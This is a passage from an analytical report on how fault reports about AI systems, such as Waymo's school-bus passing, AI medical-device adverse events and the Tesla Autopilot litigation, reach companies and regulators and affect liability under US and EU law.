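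No bus driver had reported the Waymo passes, according to Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The drivers may not have been careless. Vehicles of all kinds illegally pass Austin's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 40 times every school day. At most 19 of the 519 buses caught a Waymo pass on film, and a driver who saw one saw a single car do what dozens of others did that day. Only someone with the footage from every bus could see that Waymo's cars kept doing it.

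### The letter of 20 November

Waymo had noticed the problem too. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September and says that the company's own monitoring found it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified a cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction before the next regular update, and on 5 November Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place.

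The district's lawyers replied on 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) counts 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, and notes that five of them came after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district wanted an answer the same day.

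Waymo refused the suspension, and Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The suspension would have been expensive because Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours.

Some or all of the cars in the five later violations may still have had the old software, because Waymo installed the correction gradually between 5 and 17 November and the last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November. The five violations therefore do not prove that the correction had failed. The letter partly allowed for this, since it said the updates were working neither as intended nor as quickly as required. If Waymo had told the district on 5 November which cars had the update and when the rest would get it, the two sides could have checked whether the five cars had been updated.

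An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence because every car had the update by then. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo car passed it.

### A recall that explained only some of the cases

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, contacted Waymo four days after the district's letter and cited its 19 incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had suspended service, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The next day, NHTSA sent a formal letter with 12 sets of questions, backed by the threat of daily fines. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to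 fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and repeated that it would not suspend service.

All 3,067 recalled vehicles had received the new software by 17 November, so the recall changed nothing in the cars, but it did put the fault, its cause and its dates on the public record. Waymo does not mention the district's letter in its account of the decision, but the regulator asked about a recall only after reading about the letter, so the letter probably helped to make the update public. Waymo's engineers had identified the fault in October, but the company did not decide to treat it as a safety defect until December, and the legal deadline for telling NHTSA is counted from that decision.

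Waymo's explanation is plausible. Its cars are supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way. That would help a city bus trying to pull out, but it is dangerous beside a school bus with its stop arm extended. The correction prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way.

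The dates show that this cannot fully explain the violations. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which it did not install widely until mid-September. But the district's first violation dates from around 19 August, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six cases that Atlanta's schools had recorded since May. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. Even if all 12 were from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 cases remain unexplained. Waymo might have failed to recognise the same fault in some of those seven, but the cases from before the release must have had another cause.

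### The test in the car park and the wrong answer from Michigan

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's executive director of transportation, offered Waymo buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars. The district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's staff asked. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says the two worked together to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. The district knew which buses it ran and how their signals looked, and Waymo could not easily get this application-specific knowledge from its own logs.

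Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that there were another two or three violations afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the district's total was 24.

Waymo said that its performance had improved materially since the update. The district's figures are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. Five violations came after 14 November, in about five and a half school weeks (excluding the usual Thanksgiving and Christmas breaks), so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.9. At the old rate, there would have been about eight violations on average, but there would have been five or fewer about one time in six, assuming that violations were independent and the number of cars stayed constant.

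One of the five happened on 12 January, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal body that investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Three cars passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car then sent a message asking one of the company's remote assistants, who advise the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same.

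The software correctly stopped the car and requested help, but the person who responded gave it a wrong answer. The November correction would not have prevented this, because the car did not drive on to clear the way for the bus. The district's cameras could not have shown the difference, since on film both failures look like a car that stops for a bus and then drives on. Any inspector outside the company who sees only outputs faces the same limit. The district was right that the violations had continued, but it could not tell whether the repair had failed or there was another fault.

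NHTSA was in a better position to find out. In December, its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus. It also asked for the software version in every incident and for video of any help a remote assistant gave.

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January. It is likely to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet named a probable cause. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB makes only non-binding recommendations, whereas an NHTSA investigation can lead to a mandatory recall.

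### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall has worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* gives the query's number as RQ26006, and it covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

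According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, NHTSA lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district but marks the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential. The post also correctly notes that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

"Most" is also hard to interpret without the dates. Waymo completed the remedy on 17 November 2025, about three months into the school year, and NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year after that. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the three months before that date and 50 in the nine school months after it. More than 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to fewer than six. If the fleet also grew, the improvement per car would be greater. But Waymo presented the update as a solution, and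 it did not solve the problem if the cars still passed buses every week.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, the problem may be largely over in Austin. The lack of citations is weaker evidence for the rest of the country, because a citation requires a camera or a witness. Few school buses run in summer, so for part of this period the cars would have met few of them.

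### No collisions, and better than human drivers?

Waymo has consistently made two main arguments in its defence. The first is that none of the violations led to a collision, which nobody has disputed. The passes were therefore near misses or hazards. But the lack of collisions does not show that they were safe, because a car that drives on while a student is in the road may avoid the student through good sensors or luck.

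The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

At the district's figure of about 40 illegal passes a day, Austin's cameras would have recorded some 2,400 between 19 August and 14 November, and the 19 by Waymo cars were about 0.8% of them. Waymo cars therefore did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in those months. For the weeks after the update, the threshold is about 0.5%. The comparison depends on how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car. Peña's other statistic, that Waymo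 has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, does not help here because it measures crashes on all roads.

The comparison also matters less than Waymo suggests. It is relevant to whether a city should allow driverless cars at all, but the district asked for a temporary halt while Waymo dealt with a known fault. Cars that drive well on average can still have a fault worth stopping them for. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so each could repeat the mistake in the same situation.

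Waymo has accepted such halts elsewhere. In 2026, its cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways, and Waymo (2026) reported to NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June. In November, after more incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The Austin district had strong evidence but no comparable power, so the decision to suspend service remained with Waymo.

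On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of a vehicle in a queue and ran into the road. The car was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) says she came from behind a double-parked SUV. Neither account mentions a stopped school bus, so the injury did not come from the failure that Austin had reported.

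### San Francisco's firefighters and Uber's test manager

Two older cases ended in serious harm. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department logged problems with driverless cars from Waymo and from Cruise, which then belonged to General Motors. Cars had stopped in front of fire engines, entered emergency scenes and driven over hoses. In early August, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the California Public Utilities Commission that her department had recorded 55 incidents that year. The commission nevertheless voted three to one on 10 August to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

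A week later, a Cruise car and a fire engine on an emergency call collided, injuring the car's passenger. This was close to what the firefighters had warned about, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while it investigated. The worst injury came on 2 October, when a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had not been open about the dragging. The car had misread the collision and moved off with a person underneath, an error that the fire department's complaints did not concern, although people sometimes tell the story as one of firefighters whose warnings came true. The complaints might still have been a reason to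 expand more slowly, which would have reduced exposure to every fault, known or unknown.

In the Uber case, the warning was more closely linked to the harm. Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. Amir Efrati reported the email in The Information that December. Miller wrote that the test cars were often in accidents, that one was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the backup drivers lacked proper training. He wanted fewer cars on the road and a second person in each. Five days after the email, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not made the changes. It stopped testing after the crash, and when it returned to public roads in December, each car carried two people.

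The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It named Uber's inadequate oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor, which was close to Miller's main complaint. A second person in the car might well have saved Herzberg. The NTSB also found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, a separate fault that Miller's email did not identify. Five days was a short time for a large company to reorganise its testing, although Uber could have taken the cars off the road in an afternoon.

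### What the files on medical devices contain

Cases like these are few, and their circumstances differ. There are far more reports about medical devices, because US law requires manufacturers to report some malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone. The reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems.

Several teams have searched the FDA's records for devices that use AI. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies reports by what went wrong and what followed. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI contributed to the events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the database suits such devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled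 Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers recalls. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) draws on a search of the reports.

| Study | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 266 reports, 2015 to October 2021 | 16% involved actual harm |
| Handley and colleagues | 429 reports | 25% possibly related to AI; 35% had too little information to tell |
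| Babic and colleagues | 943 reports, 2010 to 2023, on 823 devices | Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 | 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation |
| Reuters | 1,401 reports, 2021 to October 2025 | At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming |

Most of the reports describe events in which nobody was hurt. Lyell and colleagues classed 66% as hazards, 4% as near misses and 3% as events without consequences. A further 9% disrupted care, for example by delaying it, and 2% were complaints. The reporting system therefore collects many warnings before harm occurs. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, and the pharmacist's renamed laboratory field would be one such problem. Mistakes in how people used a device made up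 only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to end in harm. This ratio is imprecise because the 7% represents fewer than 20 reports.

The 16% is not the chance that a malfunction will hurt someone. Manufacturers don't have to report the more harmless malfunctions, so many of those are missing from the file, as are those that a nurse corrected without telling anyone.

Many reports also lack the facts an engineer would need. Handley and colleagues could not determine AI's role in 148 of their 429 reports. AI played a part in 25% of all the reports if it played none in those 148, and in 60% if it played a part in all of them. Reading the reports more carefully cannot narrow that range, because the information was never written down. Babic and colleagues argue that the form contributes to the problem, since it is better suited to reporting a broken part than a model that has become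 less accurate because patients have changed since its training.

The totals also reveal little about AI devices in general, because fewer than five devices produced almost all the reports. The other 800 or so had hardly any between them. Those other devices might be very reliable or seldom used, or their errors might be the kind that nobody notices.

Recalls are a better sign that a report led to something, since a company has acknowledged a problem and acted on it. Lee and colleagues found that errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the 182 recalls. They also found more recalls among devices without reported clinical validation, which is a test of the device on patients or their data. This supports testing before release, although it does not prove that the lack of testing caused the faults. Early recalls, the 43% that came within a year, are bound to be over-represented because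 many AI devices were new to the market. A device authorised in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its fifth year by the end of 2024.

The Reuters investigation covered the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The manufacturer added AI in 2021. By November 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured, some of them by instruments that had punctured the base of the skull or damaged an artery. Two patients who had strokes sued, claiming that the AI had contributed. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection. The rise in reports is a good reason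 to investigate, but it does not establish whether the AI contributed to the injuries.

### Why the files cannot give failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. The file does not contain the number of uses, and it contains only those failures that someone noticed and reported. Roughly,

reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported.

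A reader knows the left side of the equation but usually none of the four terms on the right. Suppose hospitals use device A a million times and file 100 reports, while they use device B 10,000 times and file 10. If staff notice and report 10% of A's failures, A failed 1,000 times, or in 0.1% of uses. If they notice and report only 1% of B's failures, B also failed 1,000 times, but in 10% of uses. B therefore fails 100 times as often per use, even though it has a tenth as many reports.

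Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, which is at least nine times as many per year. The device may have become much less reliable, or its failure rate may have stayed the same while surgeons used it three times as often and became three times as likely to report a problem once they knew that the software had changed. Sales figures would help distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the operations themselves would help much more.

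The number of reports also does not equal the number of failures reported. A hospital and a manufacturer can each report the same event, and one software fault can produce dozens of reports, while a manufacturer may combine many malfunctions into a single summary.

Austin's bus cameras avoid some of these problems because they record every illegal pass in their view, whether or not a driver complains. The district can count violations per week, but it does not know how many times a Waymo car stopped correctly, so the comparison with human drivers remains unresolved.

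### Why ignored warnings dominate the public cases

The San Francisco and Tempe cases cannot show that companies and authorities usually ignore warnings, because journalists and investigators tend to look for warnings after something terrible has happened. Efrati's story about Miller's email appeared nine months after the crash. If Uber had put a second person in each car on 14 March and Herzberg had lived, hardly anyone outside the company would have heard of the email.

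Suppose inspectors send 1,000 warnings, and the recipients act on 900 and ignore 100. Serious harm follows in nine (1%) of the cases where they act and in 20 of the cases where they don't. If the press covers only cases with serious harm, 20 of the 29 cases it reports, or 69%, will involve an ignored warning, even though the recipients ignored only 10% of all warnings. The figures are invented, but press coverage will overstate how often warnings are ignored whenever ignoring a warning makes harm more likely and harm makes publicity more likely.

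The press also seldom revisits warnings that were wrong. A manager's warning of a crash that never happens does not become a news story, even if the company spent a month investigating it. After a crash, a vague complaint can look like a precise prediction, as with the firefighters' reports after the pedestrian was dragged in San Francisco.

Other missing cases could bias the public record in the opposite direction. A company can settle a claim on confidential terms, or fix a fault without disclosing that it had ignored earlier reports. NHTSA's own total for the school bus incidents is secret. Some inspectors never send a warning, and the bus drivers in Austin would have been among them if nobody had looked at the footage. The true share of ignored warnings could in principle be higher than the public cases suggest, but it is probably lower because ignored warnings tend to get more publicity.

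Austin is a partial exception to this pattern, because the case became public before any child was hurt. A public body had the evidence on film, a federal agency had already opened a file, and school buses attract attention. A pharmacist whose evidence is three corrected prescriptions has none of these advantages. To find out how often recipients act on reports like hers, somebody would have to choose a sample from a complete set of reports before knowing how any of them turned out, then track what happened to each one.

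## How does a report change the liability of developers and deployers?

Suppose the company that makes the dosing tool had ignored the pharmacist's report, and a month later a patient at another hospital lost his hearing after a week of standard doses. If he sued, his lawyers could use her report to show when the company learned of the fault. The report alone would not make the company liable, but the company could no longer argue that it couldn't have known about the danger.

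### Negligence, strict liability and notice

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this causes harm it could have foreseen. The patient would have to show that a careful company would have repaired the tool or warned hospitals in time. Under strict product liability, he would have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, not that the company was careless. But many US courts consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so what a company could have known can matter under strict liability too.

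A company has notice of a danger if it knows about the danger (actual knowledge) or has received enough information that it should know (constructive knowledge). Either is usually enough for negligence. A company that never reads its complaints may have no actual knowledge of a fault, but it has constructive knowledge of whatever a careful reader would have learned from them. The law also generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so a report that never got past the help desk still counts as notice.

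Before the pharmacist wrote to the company, the patient could have argued only that the company should have known about the problem. He would have needed an expert to testify that a careful engineer tests what happens when the kidney field is empty, and the company's expert might have disagreed. After her report, the company had actual knowledge of three wrong doses in patients with severe kidney disease. Even a vague message, such as "the doses look wrong for some patients", would have weakened the company's position, because a careful company would have asked which patients.

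A report can also be mistaken. If the company investigated competently and found nothing, a later injury would not automatically prove negligence. But if its engineers typed in patient A's values, although the pharmacist had written that staff never do this, a jury might well decide that they had not investigated what she reported.

### How a report changes the Hand formula

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L), that is, if B < P × L.

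Suppose an injury from the dosing tool would cause a loss of $5 million and an immediate repair would cost $60,000. A reasonable company would make the repair if it put the probability of such an injury before the next regular update above 1.2%, which is $60,000 divided by $5 million. Before the report, the company might put that probability at 0.1%. The expected loss is then $5,000, and the company can wait. If the report raises the estimate to 2%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the company should make the repair immediately. The report has this effect even though the tool is no more dangerous than before, because it gives the company reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

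This assumes that the company believes the report. In the earlier example of an inspector with many false alarms, only 14% of her flags were correct, compared with 72% of those a colleague had confirmed. The results below use a probability of injury of 2% when the fault is real and 0.1% when it isn't.

| What the company has received | Chance that the fault is real | Probability of injury | Expected loss | Is the repair due? |
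|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.1% | $5,000 | No |
| One unchecked flag | 14% | 0.37% | $18,300 | No |
| A flag that a colleague has confirmed | 72% | 1.47% | $73,400 | Yes |
| A fault that its own engineers have reproduced | 100% | 2% | $100,000 | Yes |

The company still can't ignore the unchecked flag, because the formula applies to every precaution and some are much cheaper than a repair. An investigation has a 14% chance of revealing a fault whose repair would save a net $40,000, so it is worth up to $5,600. An email asking hospitals to check kidney patients' doses might cost $2,000 and would save about $9,000 if it halved the risk.

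Judges and juries rarely put numbers into the formula, and AI makes the numbers harder to find. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that when a hospital uses AI to find tumours no doctor can see, the burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity", so the formula gives no answer. That seems too strong. Even if nobody can check a single scan on the spot, the hospital can compare a few hundred scans with later biopsies or stop using the tool, and both burdens are finite.

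The developer's burden can be uncertain too. Handling an empty field correctly takes a few lines of code. Correcting a neural network may require new training, which can make other answers worse, and nobody knows the full burden in advance. Htin points out, however, that developers can often send a correction over the internet for far less than a physical recall costs, which justifies expecting it sooner.

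P is the hardest number to estimate because malfunction reports do not record how often people used the product. Htin proposes requiring deployers to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, other developers would have a duty to guard against it and could not plead ignorance. The proposal would mainly help courts decide what was foreseeable.

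The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If 0.1% is the probability of an injury at one hospital, and 200 hospitals use the tool, the total expected loss is $1 million. In that case, the company should have made the repair before the pharmacist noticed anything.

Htin also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was always likely. A dated report reduces the jury's guesswork because they can read what the company knew before the accident. The report can also help the company if its files contain a prompt and careful reply.

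### Warnings after sale, malfunctions and later repairs

US product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in volumes called Restatements, which many courts follow in part. According to the 1998 volume on products, a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions determine this:

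- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Once the maker of a dosing tool has the pharmacist's report, it probably meets all four conditions. It has a list of its customers and can put a message on their screens within the hour, whereas a company that made ladders in 1990 may not know who owns them now.

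Warning customers requires less of a seller than repairing the product. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has started one and carries it out carelessly. Htin argues that AI developers should also have a continuing duty to correct known failures. A court might accept this argument for software because the Restatement was written mainly with physical goods in mind, which are expensive to recall.

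The injured patient also doesn't know about the empty field. But the Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect from a malfunction without identifying the fault. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not be solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale. If a new car's brakes fail on its first trip, for example, the driver doesn't have to prove which part broke.

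The company would answer that the hospital caused the failure by renaming a field. Reports from other hospitals could rebut this. If three hospitals with different laboratories and staff describe the same wrong dose, a local mistake is a less likely explanation. A defect is harder to infer when a system is expected to make some errors. One missed tumour is not a sign of a defect in a diagnostic tool with a stated miss rate of 5%, but missing 15% of tumours in an unselected series of patients probably is.

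Federal rules limit how plaintiffs can use a company's later repairs as evidence. Suppose the company sends out its update in May, after the patient lost his hearing in April. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, he cannot use the update to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. He can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denies this. The rule also does not stop a patient injured in June, at a hospital that never received the update, from using it to prove negligence, because the update came before that injury. State rules differ, and California's courts do not apply their version to strict liability.

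Rule 407 limits the use of repairs as evidence, but not the use of warnings that came before them. The pharmacist's report is therefore admissible in principle, even if the update that followed is not.

### The warnings in Benavides v. Tesla

One federal case shows how earlier warnings can reach a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

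The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what Tesla knew. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on country roads like this one. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's records also showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, and that he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Despite this misuse, Tesla did not train him further or significantly restrict his use of the system.

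The plaintiffs wanted punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Intentional misconduct required actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable, so constructive knowledge would not have been enough. Gross negligence meant conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives or safety.

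In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the claim for punitive damages go to trial. She held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown reckless disregard for human life, because it refused to restrict Autopilot by location "despite being warned of the dangers" and although evidence suggested that it could. Tesla relied on a decision from four months earlier, in which a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages over the death of Jeremy Banner, which also involved Autopilot. Bloom answered that the record in Banner's case seemed to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed the defect. Banner's case was also at an earlier stage, with less evidence available. The two decisions therefore do not isolate the effect of a warning, but evidence that Tesla knew of the danger was one of the main differences between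 them.

The parties then argued over which earlier crashes the jury could hear about. The court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) admitted three, including Banner's. Tesla objected that none of the other drivers had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object. Bloom replied that all of them had been distracted while using Autopilot, so their crashes tended to show Tesla had notice that its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive.

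She excluded another 229 crashes because the plaintiffs had not given her the details she had asked for: the model and year of each car, the date, any differences in the software, whether Autopilot was on, the type of collision, the alleged defect, and a non-hearsay basis for admitting the evidence. The plaintiffs had not established which of these crashes came before McGee's. An inspector who records the version, the date, the circumstances and the expected output, as the pharmacist did, preserves much of what a court will later ask for.

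A week later, with the trial under way, Bloom partly changed her mind. The court's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) explains that earlier crashes can be less similar to the present one if they are used only to show notice. An NHTSA report covered 211 frontal crashes, and the jury could therefore hear about those that happened before McGee's. It could also see Tesla's admissions about the other 18 crashes, without further details. A footnote adds that warnings received after McGee bought the car could matter too, because Tesla could have changed how it monitored drivers with an over-the-air update at virtually any time before the crash. A report about software that its developer can update may therefore count until the day of the injury, whereas the critical date for a product that never changes is usually the sale.

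Reports used in this way also avoid the usual hearsay objection. A letter that says "your tool gives the wrong dose" is admissible to prove that the company received a warning, whether or not the writer was right. It is normally not admissible to prove that the dose was wrong unless an exception applies.

But the jury could not see the NTSB's recommendation. Federal law bars the board's reports from civil suits for damages so that litigants have no reason to influence what it writes. Bloom applied the bar to the board's safety recommendations and to reports on other crashes. Only the investigators' factual reports were admissible. Bloom had relied on the recommendation, one of the clearest warnings in the case, when she allowed the claim for punitive damages in June. If a Waymo car hit a child in Austin, the family could not use the NTSB's final report on the school buses either. They could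 probably use the school district's letter of 20 November to show what Waymo knew, though Waymo might answer that a different fault had caused the injury.

A similar bar protects the reports that US hospitals must make about deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, unless the person reporting knew the information was false. It probably does not cover a pharmacist's voluntary letter about three near misses.

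In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the two were to split $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

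Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' answer that the jury had enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot. In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw the verdict out, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). Juries do not explain their awards, and this one also heard about Tesla's advertising, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million was due to the ignored warnings.

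### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, and the German cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient there could not rely on the directive directly against a private company and would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with it.

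Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or on the developer's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. The old law still governs a dosing tool already in use, but an update that substantially changes the tool can count as putting a new product on the market.

Liability is strict, so the patient need not prove that the company knew about the defect. The pharmacist's report could still affect his case, starting with the question of when the defect arose. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. The dosing company might have tried this defence, since the laboratory renamed its field after the tool was in circulation. The new directive removes the defence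 if the defect is due to software, or to the lack of an update needed for safety, and the software or update was within the manufacturer's control. The pharmacist's report is evidence that the tool needed an update, and its date shows how long the company left the tool without one.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Showing that the company itself was unaware of the defect is not enough. The company would struggle to use this defence if a pharmacist had found the problem with a protocol and three patient records. Member states may limit or abolish the defence, so the outcome of some cases will depend on national law.

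The patient may not know that her report exists. If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include complaints from other hospitals. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

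The court must also presume the same if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose of 80 mg every eight hours is not obviously wrong, at least to a judge. The pharmacist's explanation of the correct dose might make the error obvious, but nobody yet knows whether courts will accept a malfunction as obvious if it takes an expert to see it.

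The directive also requires a court to presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how an AI system caused the harm, and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Htin mentions only the first condition. Similar failures at other hospitals would be good evidence for the second. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

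European courts will also treat repairs differently from American courts. When they decide whether a product was defective, they must consider recalls and other safety interventions, although an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. If a company corrects its tool after a report, the correction may therefore be used against it in Europe, but under the directive the company also takes a legal risk if it leaves out a necessary update.

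The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for professional purposes. It does not cover a family that loses only benefit payments because a welfare office's tool wrongly stopped them. The family must rely on other rules, usually national law that requires them to prove fault.

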